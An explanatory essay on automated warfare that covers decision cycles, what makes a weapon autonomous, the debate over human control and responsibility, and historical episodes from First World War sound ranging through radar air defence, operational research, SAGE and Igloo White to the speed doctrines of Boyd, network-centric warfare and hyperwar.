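# Science, speed and human responsibility in automated warfare

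## Decision cycles, automation and responsibility

Automated warfare is fighting in which machines and software do things soldiers once did themselves, such as spotting and identifying a target, aiming and firing. It is part of a longer development called scientification (in German, *Verwissenschaftlichung*), in which measurement, calculation and technical systems replace military craft and experience. For example, gunners who once used their own skill to judge range by eye came to read it off a radar screen, relying on physics and on people far away who built and tested the set. Artificial intelligence (AI), here mostly software that learns patterns from data, extends this to recognizing targets and proposing what to do about them. Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was on its way to crowding out human decisions in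 war, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

### One engagement, from first contact to assessment

In short-range air defence, the whole engagement lasts less than a minute. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl 2020), a study for the German parliament's office of technology assessment, describes several such systems, including the German MANTIS, the American Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome. Radar detects small, fast objects, a computer classifies them by how strongly they reflect the beam, and a cannon or an interceptor missile engages them. Once a crew has activated such a system, it can in principle do all this without further human action.

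In a simple example with invented figures, a gun battery guards a camp. Its radar detects an object ten kilometres away, flying towards the camp at 250 metres a second, so it will arrive in forty seconds. The computer builds a track from repeated radar echoes and projects that it will end among the tents. By the tenth second, the computer has compared the object's speed, path and radar reflection with stored profiles. It has also sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and has received no answer. The screen shows "rocket". The gun's range is only two kilometres, so it cannot usefully fire before second 32, which leaves twenty-two seconds to decide whether to fire. The gun fires, the shells take about two seconds to reach the object, and the radar then shows whether the track has broken up. If it has not, there is time for one more burst.

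The crew and its equipment have now completed one decision cycle, a repeated sequence that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd called the "OODA loop" after its four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, take the loop from US Marine Corps doctrine and treat it as the basic sequence of all command and control. In the example, radar contact is observing. Classification is orienting, or making sense of the contact. In this step the echo is identified as an incoming rocket, and an error here affects every later step. Checking the radar after the burst is observing again, which is why Boyd drew the sequence as a loop.

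A kill chain is narrower than a decision cycle. It consists of the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. A brigade staff deciding where to put its fuel depots, for example, goes through a decision cycle without a kill chain.

Tempo is the rate at which a force completes decision cycles relative to its opponent. A battery that completes a cycle in forty seconds has a high tempo against a rocket crew that needs five minutes to reload and aim again, but a low tempo against drone pilots who change course every ten seconds, because each turn makes the track out of date before the gun can fire on it.

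Parts of the engagement already run at machine speed, which is too fast for a person to consider each step before the next one follows. Nobody in the crew checks the individual echoes, for example. The operator still has twenty-two seconds to decide whether to fire, which is just enough time to look at a screen and ask a question. If the object flew three times as fast, it would come within range of the gun in less than eleven seconds. The computer needs ten seconds to classify it, so the operator would have about two thirds of a second. If twelve rockets came at once at the original speed, the operator would have less than two seconds for each. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, reports the term "hyperwar" for the point at which people can no longer follow the fighting as a whole.

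### What makes a weapon autonomous

Engineers tend to call a machine automated if it follows fixed steps in conditions its designers foresaw, and autonomous if it can pursue a task through unforeseen events. By that standard the gun is automated, because it deals with small objects in open air and has only one response to them. Grünwald and Kehl describe autonomous weapons in similar terms, and found in 2020 that none yet existed in the strict sense.

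Military policy mostly uses another test. The United States has told UN negotiators that its forces class a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication. A fairly simple gun therefore counts as an autonomous weapon when its crew sets it to select and fire at targets by itself. This test is more useful for questions of responsibility because it depends on whether a person chose the target.

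The word "select" can suggest more than the system does. *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the mechanism as a comparison, in which sensors register heat, movement, shape or speed and the system checks the readings against a stored target profile. People wrote or trained that profile, perhaps years earlier, but nobody chose the particular object when the system matched it to the profile.

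The US military can class the same weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how an operator uses it. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds.

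Government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, put more weight on what the system can do. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, their draft, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. In September 2026 the group's chair explained a later wording, saying that a system's capability decides whether it is covered, whatever purpose its designers had in mind, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. The chair also distinguished a crew that picks out a particular enemy formation, and so determines a specific group of targets, from one that names only a class, such as tanks, and leaves the system to select which objects in that class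 to attack.

Human and automated targeting decisions can be hard to separate, as in the Russian drone attack that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to a New York Times investigation that Outlook India summarizes, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and its software then selected a specific object there, probably the propane tanks.

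A decision-support system, which is software that analyses data or proposes targets and plans, stops one step earlier and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s and places them in three steps of Boyd's loop. They sort raw intelligence and assemble a picture of the situation for the observe and orient steps, then generate and rank courses of action for the decide step. In the battery, a support system would colour the track red and propose a burst at second 32, and the operator would decide whether to press the button.

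Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, may mean that the operator hasn't really decided. An operator who has watched two hundred red tracks turn out to be rockets may well approve the next one without examining it. Wood and colleagues list this among the more common objections to support systems, but they also warn against assuming that an objection to one kind of military AI applies to another, since a tool that sorts satellite pictures and a weapon that fires by itself fail in different ways.

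In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande (2026) argue that the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets to drones counts as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator, even though it stays on a server. The paper also shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". It states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but a few pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

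### In, on and out of the loop

Ten seconds into the engagement, when the screen shows "rocket", what the operator still has to do depends on how the crew has set up the battery.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The operator looks at the track, perhaps calls the airfield to ask whether any of its aircraft are in the air, and approves the burst or withholds approval. If the operator does nothing, the gun does not fire and the rocket lands. With a human on the loop, a person can stop the attack but need not approve it. A countdown runs, and the gun fires at second 32 unless the operator has pressed the stop button. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US definition, which counts supervised weapons of this kind as autonomous too. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves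 the burst or can stop it. People made their choices earlier, when they switched the battery on and set which part of the sky it would cover and which profiles it would fire at.

These phrases are common in the debate but have no agreed legal meaning. American policy did not contain the words "human in the loop" when CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* appeared, shortly before the policy was revised in 2023. They are also a poor guide to the quality of the decision. Grünwald and Kehl find the formula far too coarse to settle who is the author of an act. In the example of the twelve rockets, an operator who approves twelve bursts at under two seconds each is in the loop but has judged almost nothing. An officer who closed the airspace at dawn, checked that no flights were due and limited the gun to small objects on a steep descending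 path is out of the loop by noon, but has arguably decided more. Many campaigners and some governments therefore want a legal rule requiring meaningful human control, which means that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs.

Armies differ in how much they let subordinates decide. Under mission command, from the German *Auftragstaktik*, a superior states the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The battery's commander would receive the order to protect the camp until evening and decide where to place the gun and when to let it fire by itself.

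### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppose the object was a friendly jet, not a rocket. It was flying home with a broken radio responder, and the burst killed its crew of two. "Who is responsible?" then covers at least four questions, and much of the disagreement over automated weapons comes from people answering different ones.

Responsibility can mean the duty to decide well, which exists whether or not anything goes wrong. The US Department of Defense places this duty on everyone who authorizes, directs or operates such weapons, and requires them to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. In the battery, it falls on the operator with the button, as well as the commander who chose automatic fire and the officials who accepted the classifier after testing.

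We morally blame people for past actions if they could have known the relevant facts and acted differently. An operator who had twenty-two seconds, an empty screen and a telephone to the airfield could be blamed. It is hard to see what an operator with two thirds of a second could be blamed for, but whoever designed the post to allow so little time may bear responsibility.

Legal rules can hold people and institutions liable even when nobody blames them. For example, a court may acquit a commander while the state compensates the victims' families. Conduct that everyone considers dishonorable may also be legal. The law of armed conflict places obligations on states and people, not on weapons.

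The obligation to explain means that someone has to give an account of what happened to those entitled to ask, whether a superior, a parliament or the pilots' relatives. It applies even if nobody is guilty. Meeting it requires records of what the radar registered, which profile matched and why, and an officer who can read them. An army can meet the obligation in full without punishing anyone, and quickly punishing a corporal is not enough to meet it.

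Separating the four meanings of responsibility helps clarify the term "responsibility gap". It refers to a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour came between the decision and the result. People who see such a gap usually have blame and criminal guilt in mind. Even if nobody deserves blame for the crew's deaths, someone may have had a duty to prevent them, the state may still have obligations, and the families may still be owed an explanation.

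### The dispute

Those who put speed first agree with Boyd that the side which completes its decision cycles faster will beat the slower one. Bondar and Mande expect the country that first builds software to direct whole forces of drones to gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power, and in their view human operators cannot keep up with the data or the pace. The German general Wolf von Baudissin concluded that the more technical and lethal war becomes, the more responsibility its soldiers must carry. He is associated with *Innere Führung*, the German armed forces' leadership philosophy, which ties military obedience to conscience, law and democratic citizenship. Others rely more on law than on the soldier. The ICRC (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch's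 *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a binding treaty, partly out of fear that accountability for unlawful killings will erode. A general who wants a faster staff may also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the three positions differ on four questions. Does deciding faster than the enemy win wars, or only some engagements? Can people still judge when the steps before and after their judgment run at machine speed? Who answers for an attack that goes wrong, and in which of the four senses? And if both sides have built forces that react within seconds, can anyone still stop a clash that neither government wanted?

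## How science sped up military action before AI

Armies measured, calculated and timed their fighting long before they had computers. Bousquet's *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, a 2007 doctoral thesis that later became a book, divides this history into four periods, each with a leading science and a typical machine. In the mechanistic period, in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the machine was the clock, and Frederick the Great's Prussian soldiers carried out rehearsed movements in an order their commander had fixed beforehand. In the thermodynamic period, in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the machine was the engine, and armies tried to raise and direct energy of every kind, from fuel and explosives to national enthusiasm. The cybernetic period began with the Second World War and the computer. Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback, in which a system measures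 the result of its last action and corrects the next one. Bousquet calls the last period "chaoplexic", after the sciences of chaos and complexity. Its model is the network, whose parts coordinate with one another without waiting for orders from headquarters.

The periods differ mainly in how commanders dealt with uncertainty. In the mechanistic and cybernetic periods, they tried to remove it by controlling everything from the centre. Thermodynamic and chaoplexic thinkers expected uncertainty and left more to subordinates. Bousquet places the German practice of mission command in the thermodynamic period. The scheme puts the main cases in a sensible order, though the artillery of the First World War fits it less well.

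### Guns that fired without ranging shots

On the Western Front, heavy guns mostly fired at targets their crews could not see. To silence an enemy battery, gunners had to locate it and then hit it, and scientists shortened both steps.

In 1914, Charles Nordmann, an astronomer at the Paris Observatory, worked out how to locate a gun from the different times at which its sound reached several listening posts, according to the International Encyclopedia of the First World War. Lawrence Bragg developed the British version, which used an array of microphones. He was a 25-year-old second lieutenant when he learned in 1915 that he and his father had won the Nobel Prize in physics, according to Van der Kloot's *Lawrence Bragg's Role in the Development of Sound-Ranging in World War I* (2005).

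Sound travels at about 340 metres a second. If microphone A picks up a boom half a second before microphone B, the gun is 170 metres closer to A than to B. On a map, the places that meet that condition form a curve called a hyperbola. A second pair of microphones gives a second curve, and the gun is where the two cross. The method needs accurate microphone positions, which surveyors fixed to within a metre, according to Canadians at Arms. Wind and temperature also change the result, so the British set off test charges behind their own lines to measure the effect.

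According to Acoustics Today (2020), a British sound-ranging section had 21 men, including a photographer, telephonists and three forward observers. When an observer heard a gun, he pressed a key that started the recording film. The section's report to the artillery typically gave the calibre and number of the guns and the target they had been firing at. The army had sixteen such sections by June 1916. Sound ranging made it faster to find the target, but people still decided which sounds to record and which batteries to shell. In response, one German field order forbade batteries to fire when the sector was quiet, especially in an east wind, which carried the sound towards the British. If a battery had to fire, its neighbour was to fire a few rounds too, to confuse the recording.

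The second step was aiming. Early in the war, crews "registered" a target by firing ranging shots and correcting their aim until they hit it. The Long, Long Trail's *How the British artillery developed and became a war-winning factor in 1914-1918* says this was slow and wasteful, lost the element of surprise and revealed the guns' position. Predicted fire replaced the ranging shots with a calculation. Gunners took the target's position from an accurate map, worked out direction and elevation, and corrected for the weather and for their gun's muzzle velocity, the speed at which a shell leaves the barrel. If air resistance is ignored, range grows with the square of that speed, so a worn gun with a muzzle velocity one per cent too low drops its shells about two per cent short. At eight kilometres that is 160 metres, enough to miss a battery.

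The British used the method on a large scale at Cambrai on November 20, 1917, with 1,003 guns and howitzers and 378 tanks, according to History Today's *The Tank and Visions of Future War*. Crews had already fired each gun behind the lines to establish its accuracy, and there was no preliminary bombardment. The barrage hit the German batteries while the tanks crushed the barbed wire, according to the Western Front Association's *The Battle of Cambrai*. A Houghton Mifflin textbook account puts the first day's advance at two to three miles, while Imperial War Museums' *How the Battle of Cambrai changed fighting tactics on the Western Front* puts it at around five. Both describe a striking success, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the guns, because the tanks were also part of the surprise. More than half of the tanks were out of action by evening, and the advance then slowed.

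With predicted fire, surveyors, map-makers and test crews did the work of aiming beforehand, out of the enemy's sight. According to the newspaper report *Gun Location*, Ernest Marsden, a physicist who had spent part of the war locating German guns, recalled in a 1919 lecture that the early maps were accurate in detail but still inadequate for modern artillery. The method also needed the front to stay still long enough for people to prepare. The forum discussion *Artillery* (2004) is weak evidence, but one contributor says that predicted fire became less feasible in the last hundred days of the war, when the guns were constantly moving and firing.

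All this dates from Bousquet's thermodynamic period, and the shells fit that period because they delivered energy. But a barrage calculated in advance and fired to a timetable looks more like Frederick's clockwork, and microphones used to locate guns by their sound supply information, which Bousquet treats as the central idea of the cybernetic period.

### From detection to take-off in 1940

Britain's air-defence network sped up the flow of information from radar stations to pilots. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of British radar, wanted the system to include the reporting of results from the start, and in 1937 he set up a group at Bawdsey in Suffolk to work on it, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. The group worked with the Royal Air Force (RAF) to develop the filter room, where staff compared raw reports from several radar stations and judged which ones came from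 the same raid. The scientist Henry Tizard prompted trials at Biggin Hill that tested how ground controllers could direct fighters to an approaching aircraft.

During the Battle of Britain, the coastal radar chain reported to the filter room at Bentley Priory, the headquarters of Fighter Command. The filter room sent the filtered tracks to group operations rooms, which chose the squadrons, and to sector operations rooms, which guided the fighters by radio.

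Rounded, illustrative figures show why minutes mattered. Radar picks up a raid 75 miles from the coast. The bombers fly at three miles a minute, so they will reach the coast in twenty-five minutes. Pilots waiting beside their aircraft need three minutes to take off and another fifteen to climb to 20,000 feet, so the order must reach them by the seventh minute. If reporting and filtering take four minutes, the controller has three minutes to decide whether the raid is the main attack or a feint, and which squadron to send. If the order comes two minutes late, the fighters will be about 2,700 feet too low when the bombers arrive.

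Without radar, the first warning of a raid would have come from people watching the sky at the coast. Even if fighters were ordered up at once, they would have taken eighteen minutes to reach altitude. By then the bombers would have been 54 miles inland, about as far as London is from the south coast. Avoiding this delay would have meant keeping fighters in the air all day. The radar network let them stay on the ground until a raid was close, which saved aircraft and gave pilots time to recover, as the RAF Benevolent Fund notes.

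Better information also let commanders keep reserves in the right places. German formations from Norway and Denmark attacked the north-east, expecting weak defences, but radar detected them at long range and squadrons in northern England took off in time, according to *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations* (Battle of Britain 1940).

By the end of the battle, interception rates of over 90 per cent were not uncommon, according to the publisher Haynes, compared with about 30 per cent during the Battle of France, when the RAF had no such network. The comparison is suggestive, but the campaign in France differed in other ways, since the RAF was fighting beside an army in retreat. The network also had a bottleneck in its filter room, which an operational research report of January 1940 found overloaded, over-centralised and far below standard, according to MiGFlug's *The Radar Net That Won the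 Battle of Britain*, a company blog article. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, nevertheless refused to hand the filtering down to the groups until the Air Staff forced him to in October.

The network fits Bousquet's cybernetic model very well. Radar measured, the filter room processed the measurements, the fighters acted on them, and radar measured again. The network relied on telephones, counters on a map table and human calculation, years before cybernetics was named or air defence used computers.

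### Blackett's arithmetic

Operational research applies scientific methods to improve how forces use the equipment they already have. The British began it in the late 1930s, and its best-known leader was the physicist Patrick Blackett, a former naval officer. He led teams at the RAF's Coastal Command and then at the Admiralty, working largely on the war against German submarines.

One problem the analysts studied was how deep to set depth charges, bombs that explode at a preset depth. Aircraft crews set them deep because submarines dived when their lookouts spotted an aircraft. But if a submarine had been under for long, the aircrew no longer knew where it was and would probably miss at any setting. The submarines they could hit had just dived and were still near the surface. The analysts recommended a shallower setting, and successful attacks increased so much that the Germans thought the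 British had a new explosive, according to Bousquet.

Analysts also studied the size of convoys, the groups in which merchant ships crossed the Atlantic under escort. They noticed that large convoys lost a smaller percentage of their ships than small ones. The reason is partly geometrical. If each ship needs the same area of sea and the convoy is roughly circular, a convoy of 90 ships covers 2.25 times the area of a convoy of 40. Its perimeter is only 1.5 times as long, because the perimeter grows with the square root of the area. If six escorts can guard the smaller convoy, nine can guard the larger one at the same spacing.

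Suppose, again with invented figures, that 360 ships have to cross. In convoys of 40, they form nine convoys and need 54 escorts, while in convoys of 90 they form four and need 36. If submarines find half of the convoys and sink four ships in each, the larger convoys reduce losses from eighteen ships (5 per cent) to eight (about 2.2 per cent). This result depends on the assumption that a submarine pack sinks about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one. That is plausible when escorts and the supply of torpedoes limit an attack, but only the loss records could confirm it.

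This work helped the navy learn faster, though it did not speed up any engagement, and a large convoy takes longer to assemble than a small one. Captains might take years to notice a pattern that analysts with the records of hundreds of crossings could find in weeks. The Admiralty still had to decide whether to put so many ships in one place.

Bousquet, following the military historian Martin van Creveld, explains the success partly by the setting. Sea and air are simpler and more uniform than land, and the same kinds of operation recur often enough to be counted. After the war, American analysts moved from improving existing forces to choosing future ones, work they called systems analysis. Comparing two bombers on ten variables can mean 1,024 combinations (2 to the tenth power), and comparing four can mean 1,048,576 (4 to the tenth power). Computers could handle the calculations, but there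 were no loss records from nuclear war to check the results against. Alain Enthoven, a systems analyst at the Pentagon, once told a general, "I have fought as many nuclear wars as you have." Some analysts used results from simulated battles as data for further models.

### Command as a calculation

Jet bombers shortened the warning time again. At nine miles a minute, a jet covers the 75 miles of the earlier example in just over eight minutes, and a four-minute reporting chain would use up about half that time. The US Air Force responded with SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computers that took over much of the work of the filter room. Radar stations sent their data by telephone line, and the computers calculated the position and speed of many aircraft at once. Operators saw the tracks on screens and pointed a light gun at a track to request more information. The system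 then passed target data to interceptor aircraft and missiles.

Most computers of the time worked in batches, so users submitted a job and waited for the printout. SAGE had to produce results while the aircraft was still flying. It sped up plotting, tracking and passing on data, while operators still judged tracks and assigned weapons. The related Nike missiles automated more of the process. Radar followed both the missile and its target, and a computer on the ground corrected the missile's course and sent the command to explode at the closest point. The computer controlled this last stage because it happened too quickly for a person to control by hand.

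SAGE cost between eight and twelve billion dollars, more than the Manhattan Project. By the time it was completed in 1963, the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles, and SAGE was largely useless against them. It never faced a bomber attack, so its value in war is unknown. Later American command systems adopted its principle of central control by computer, beginning with a worldwide network in 1962.

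Soviet officers applied similar ideas to land forces under the name "troop control" (*upravlenie voiskami*). Soviet officials first condemned cybernetics as bourgeois, but the Communist Party congress of 1961 praised it as vital to a revolution in military affairs. The term "cybernetics" came to cover much of what Western armies called operational research. V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov set out the approach in *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* (1972), which treats command as a process that staffs can calculate and time.

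For example, an enemy column 60 kilometres away that moves at 15 kilometres an hour will arrive in four hours. A brigade needs two and a half hours to move into its path and dig in, and sending out the orders takes half an hour, so the staff has one hour to plan. If the staff spends two hours on a better plan, the brigade will still be on the road when the enemy arrives. This approach treats the time a headquarters spends deciding as something to budget, like fuel. Calculation can shorten the planning and compare possible routes, but the commander still chooses where to fight and what to risk. It is uncertain how much time Soviet forces saved in practice, because Soviet secrecy left little evidence of how they used these methods.

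As war became more technical, soldiers' work also changed. Warburg's *Soldatische Subjektivität in avancierten Militärorganisationen*, a German study of soldiers in technically advanced forces, cites figures showing that 93.2 per cent of the US Army's lower ranks and non-commissioned officers had combat jobs in the Civil War, 34.1 per cent by the First World War and 28.8 per cent by 1954. Superiors often knew less about a machine than the specialist who ran it, so they checked results and left the details to the specialist. Baudissin would see this dependence on subordinates as a reason to give them more responsibility, but bureaucracy tended to limit it. In 1977, the rules and orders for one independent company of the West German forces filled more than 27 metres of shelf. Warburg quotes an officer's complaint that this left hardly any room for mission command.

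### Counting trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to automate the search for targets on land. From 1967 to 1972 its air force ran Igloo White, a programme against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the south. The programme cost nearly a billion dollars a year. Sensors along the trail detected sound, heat, vibration and the smell of urine, and sent signals to a control centre in Thailand. The centre passed target information to patrolling jets and could also control the release of their bombs. Finding a target, calculating where to strike and releasing the weapon were all partly automatic, but people had placed the sensors, chosen the area and set the rules for what counted as a target.

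The weak step in the kill chain was the last one, assessing the result. Officials claimed that the programme destroyed 90 per cent of the equipment moving down the trail. The number of trucks reported destroyed in 1970 was higher than the number Americans believed existed in all of North Vietnam. This does not prove the reports wrong, because the North Vietnamese could import replacements, but so many destroyed trucks should have left wrecks, and observers identified far fewer. The North Vietnamese and their Laotian allies had also learned to fool the sensors. In 1972 they still had enough equipment in the south for major operations with tanks and artillery, which is hard to reconcile with losses of 90 per cent.

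An example with invented figures shows how such a count can go wrong. Sensors register 1,000 trucks in a week when only 600 have passed. Analysts assume that air strikes destroyed half of the 1,000 and record 500 kills, when the bombs hit only 60. If the sensors register fewer trucks the following week, the analysts may take this as confirmation, although the drivers may have found a way around the sensors. Faster computers would produce the wrong number sooner. The defenders of 1940 could check their information more easily, because observers could see the raids once they crossed the coast and pilots reported whether they had met them.

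Igloo White resembled the wider American effort. American forces in Vietnam had one radio for every 4.5 soldiers, compared with one for every 38.6 in the Second World War, but reports of enemy movements often arrived too late to act on. Bousquet said in an interview with the Swedish Defence University, *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war* (2022), that the hierarchical system tended to jam and that the obsession with information sometimes misled the Americans about how the war was going. Commanders had to meet targets for enemy dead, which gave units a reason to inflate their reports. Van Creveld concedes, however, that it was very hard to judge progress without such statistics in a guerrilla war with no front line. Bousquet also accepts that the United States lost for several reasons, many of them political.

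### Where the four periods overlap

Bousquet sees the failure in Vietnam as the start of the move towards chaoplexic warfare, in which he includes Boyd's decision cycle and the later American doctrine of network-centric warfare. But the older, centralised model still worked in some places. In 1991 a centralised American force comprehensively defeated Iraq's army, which was also centralised, in open desert, where targets are easier to find than under jungle. This suggests that the model's success depends at least as much on terrain and the enemy's methods as on the period.

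The scheme's dates are also a problem. Bousquet makes the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz the leading thinker of thermodynamic war because he saw war as dynamic and unpredictable. Clausewitz may share that outlook with thermodynamics, but he can't have taken it from the finished theory, because he died in 1831, two decades before physicists formulated the first and second laws.

In a later interview with E-International Relations, Bousquet treated the sequence less strictly, saying that the periods "overlay one another". He gave the war in Ukraine as an example, with trenches and heavy artillery alongside drone swarms. Many commentators credited Ukraine's early successes to decentralised command and blamed Russia's failures on its hierarchy, but Bousquet thought this explanation was probably too simple.

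## The case for deciding faster than the enemy

Boyd developed his theory from air combat. As a young pilot in the Korean War, he flew the American F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which climbed and turned better and had more powerful guns. F-86 pilots still shot down 3.7 aircraft for each one they lost, according to Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare*. The article attributes this to the F-86's better radar and its canopy, which let the pilot see in every direction and so decide sooner. This is weak evidence for a theory of war, because it leaves out the pilots' training and because the better view was itself an advantage of the aircraft.

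Boyd drew a slightly different lesson in his briefing slides, which he revised for two decades and never turned into a book. Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* reprints them. He wanted a fighter that could lose and regain energy quickly, so that its pilot could change manoeuvres before an opponent had adjusted to the previous one. He then extended this to fighting in general, arguing that to win, a force should keep a faster tempo than its enemy or, better, "get inside" the enemy's decision cycle.

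### What "getting inside" means

Suppose a defender holds a river with one reserve force and needs 60 minutes to get from a scout's report to troops in position, while the attacker needs only 20. At noon, scouts report the attacker at the northern bridge. The attacker shifts to a ford in the middle at 12:20 and to the southern bridge at 12:40. At 1:00 the reserve arrives in the north, while the attacker is crossing in the south. The defender's staff did everything correctly, but the attacker moved twice before the reserve was in position.

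If only the arithmetic mattered, the defender would stay an hour behind, but Boyd expected the gap to grow because it confuses the defender. The faster side's actions look ambiguous, so its opponents cannot form a mental picture that fits them. Reports contradict the commander's beliefs, new orders cancel old ones, and subordinates stop trusting headquarters, so the next cycle takes longer than the last. Boyd wanted to cause this confusion more than to destroy the enemy's equipment. But the effect depends on how the defender reacts. A commander who recognizes the first moves as feints and keeps the reserve in the centre loses much less.

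### Why orientation mattered more than speed

Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop". He meant the images and impressions of the world that people bring to a situation, which come from their culture, inherited make-up and earlier experience as well as from the events in front of them. This is broader than the air-defence example, where orienting meant classifying a radar echo. Orientation shapes what people look for, which options they consider and how they act. If it is wrong, a faster cycle only produces wrong actions sooner. In the river example, a defender who needs just ten minutes but is convinced the attack must come in the north will send more troops north every ten minutes.

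*Speed versus Quickness*, an article on a website about Boyd's ideas, describes a similar case. Side A spends a long time preparing an elaborate deception and watches how side B interprets it. Side B reacts quickly, but to a false picture. The article argues that Boyd would have said that A had the quicker loop because it controlled the pace and shape of events, even though each of B's cycles took less time. By this reading, cycles per hour are a poor measure of who is ahead.

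Boyd also doubted that equipment would supply the speed he wanted. After American failures that included the evacuation of Saigon and the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, he complained that the armed forces' answer was always more sensors, computers and communications, an approach he thought "emphasizes hardware as the solution". He proposed instead to put leaders and subordinates through the same varied experiences until they understood one another with few words. Two company commanders who have trained together for a year may need only one sentence to coordinate an attack, while strangers need a written order. Trust saves that time. Boyd took much of this from German officers and their practice of mission command. He also warned that rapid and varied action without harmony and initiative ends in chaos on one's own side.

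Grant Hammond, Boyd's biographer, adds in his introduction to the slides that rapidity included knowing when to slow down. James Johnson (2022) uses Boyd's own emphasis on orientation to criticize plans to automate the loop with machine learning. He argues that people orient themselves in unfamiliar situations largely through perception, emotion and rules of thumb.

### Speed from networks

In January 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka applied the argument to entire armed forces. They called this network-centric warfare, and one of their models was the retailer Wal-Mart. Its suppliers saw each sale as soon as the tills recorded it, and adjusted production and delivery without waiting for a manager to place an order. Cebrowski and Garstka expected a networked force to gain "speed of command" in the same way, along with "self-synchronization", in which units coordinate among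 themselves to carry out the commander's intent. Sinex, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that they gave neither term a specific definition.

The Pentagon set out the reasoning in a 2001 report to Congress. According to a summary by AFCEA, an association for military communications, networking helps units share information, which improves the information itself and gives them a common picture of the situation. That picture lets them coordinate directly and speeds up command, and all this makes missions much more effective. For example, when a tank crew marks an enemy column on its screen, an artillery battery sees the mark at the same moment and can fire without a request going through brigade headquarters. But if the crew has marked a friendly column by mistake, the error reaches the battery just as quickly.

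Advocates also hoped that such advantages would build up. In business, a small early lead can shut out a rival for good, as VHS videotape shut out Betamax. Advocates called this "lockout" and hoped that a few fast moves at the start of a war would close off the enemy's options one after another. Smith, in *Network-Centric Warfare*, observes that many accounts of the concept described the technology and promised that it would get inside the enemy's loop, but did not settle what it would bring to warfare. The Marine colonel Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, objected to the prediction that the network's owner would dominate so completely that enemies would have to submit. He also disliked the use of business studies to support that prediction. Business competitors, unlike enemies in war, do not usually sabotage each other's equipment.

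Network-centric warfare had a wider reach than Boyd's theory, though somewhat less depth. It showed how thousands of people might act on the same information, but people who share information don't necessarily understand it the same way.

During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, American headquarters in Kuwait and Qatar received more reports than their staffs could process, and many were duplicated, vague or contradictory, according to the Hudson Institute article. Sales data have few of these problems. The doctrine's supporters mostly concluded that people were now the slow part of the process and that machines would have to do more of the sorting, though critics could take the same problems as a reason to doubt the doctrine.

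### Hyperwar and its successors

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, took that conclusion furthest. In a 2017 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, they described "hyperwar", conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop. Automated decisions would cut the time for each cycle to almost nothing, and machines would carry out many actions at once. Boyd had wanted people to decide faster than other people, whereas Allen and Husain expected the contest to become too fast for people to take part in most decisions.

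Husain and Allen wrote elsewhere that AI would minimize human decision-making in the vast majority of the processes needed to wage war, and would probably change where in the loop people sit, but they did not predict that people would disappear from war. In a talk summarized by the research company NSI, Allen shared Boyd's interest in the enemy's mind. He argued that if American leaders move quickly through the loop, their opponents must cut their own decision time towards zero, which leads to "moral collapse". He wanted the United States to adopt the technology early for that reason. Husain later repeated that hyperwar would eventually minimize human control over most decisions. As the head of a company selling AI, he had a commercial interest in the forecast, which is a reason to check it rather than dismiss it.

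Decision-centric warfare, a concept that the US Department of Defense has worked on, gives machines a smaller role and deals more directly with the opponent. According to the Hudson article, it uses AI and uncrewed weapons to decide faster than the enemy. AI would propose plans to a commander, who would decide, while electronic warfare and disinformation would confuse and delay the enemy's decisions. Tempo is defined as a ratio, so slowing the enemy also gives an advantage. If both sides need 60 minutes, one of them can become 1.5 times as fast as the other by cutting its own cycle to 40 minutes, or by jamming and misleading the enemy until the enemy's cycle takes 90. The second method takes no time away from one's own people, so it is the easiest version of the speed doctrine to combine with careful human judgment.

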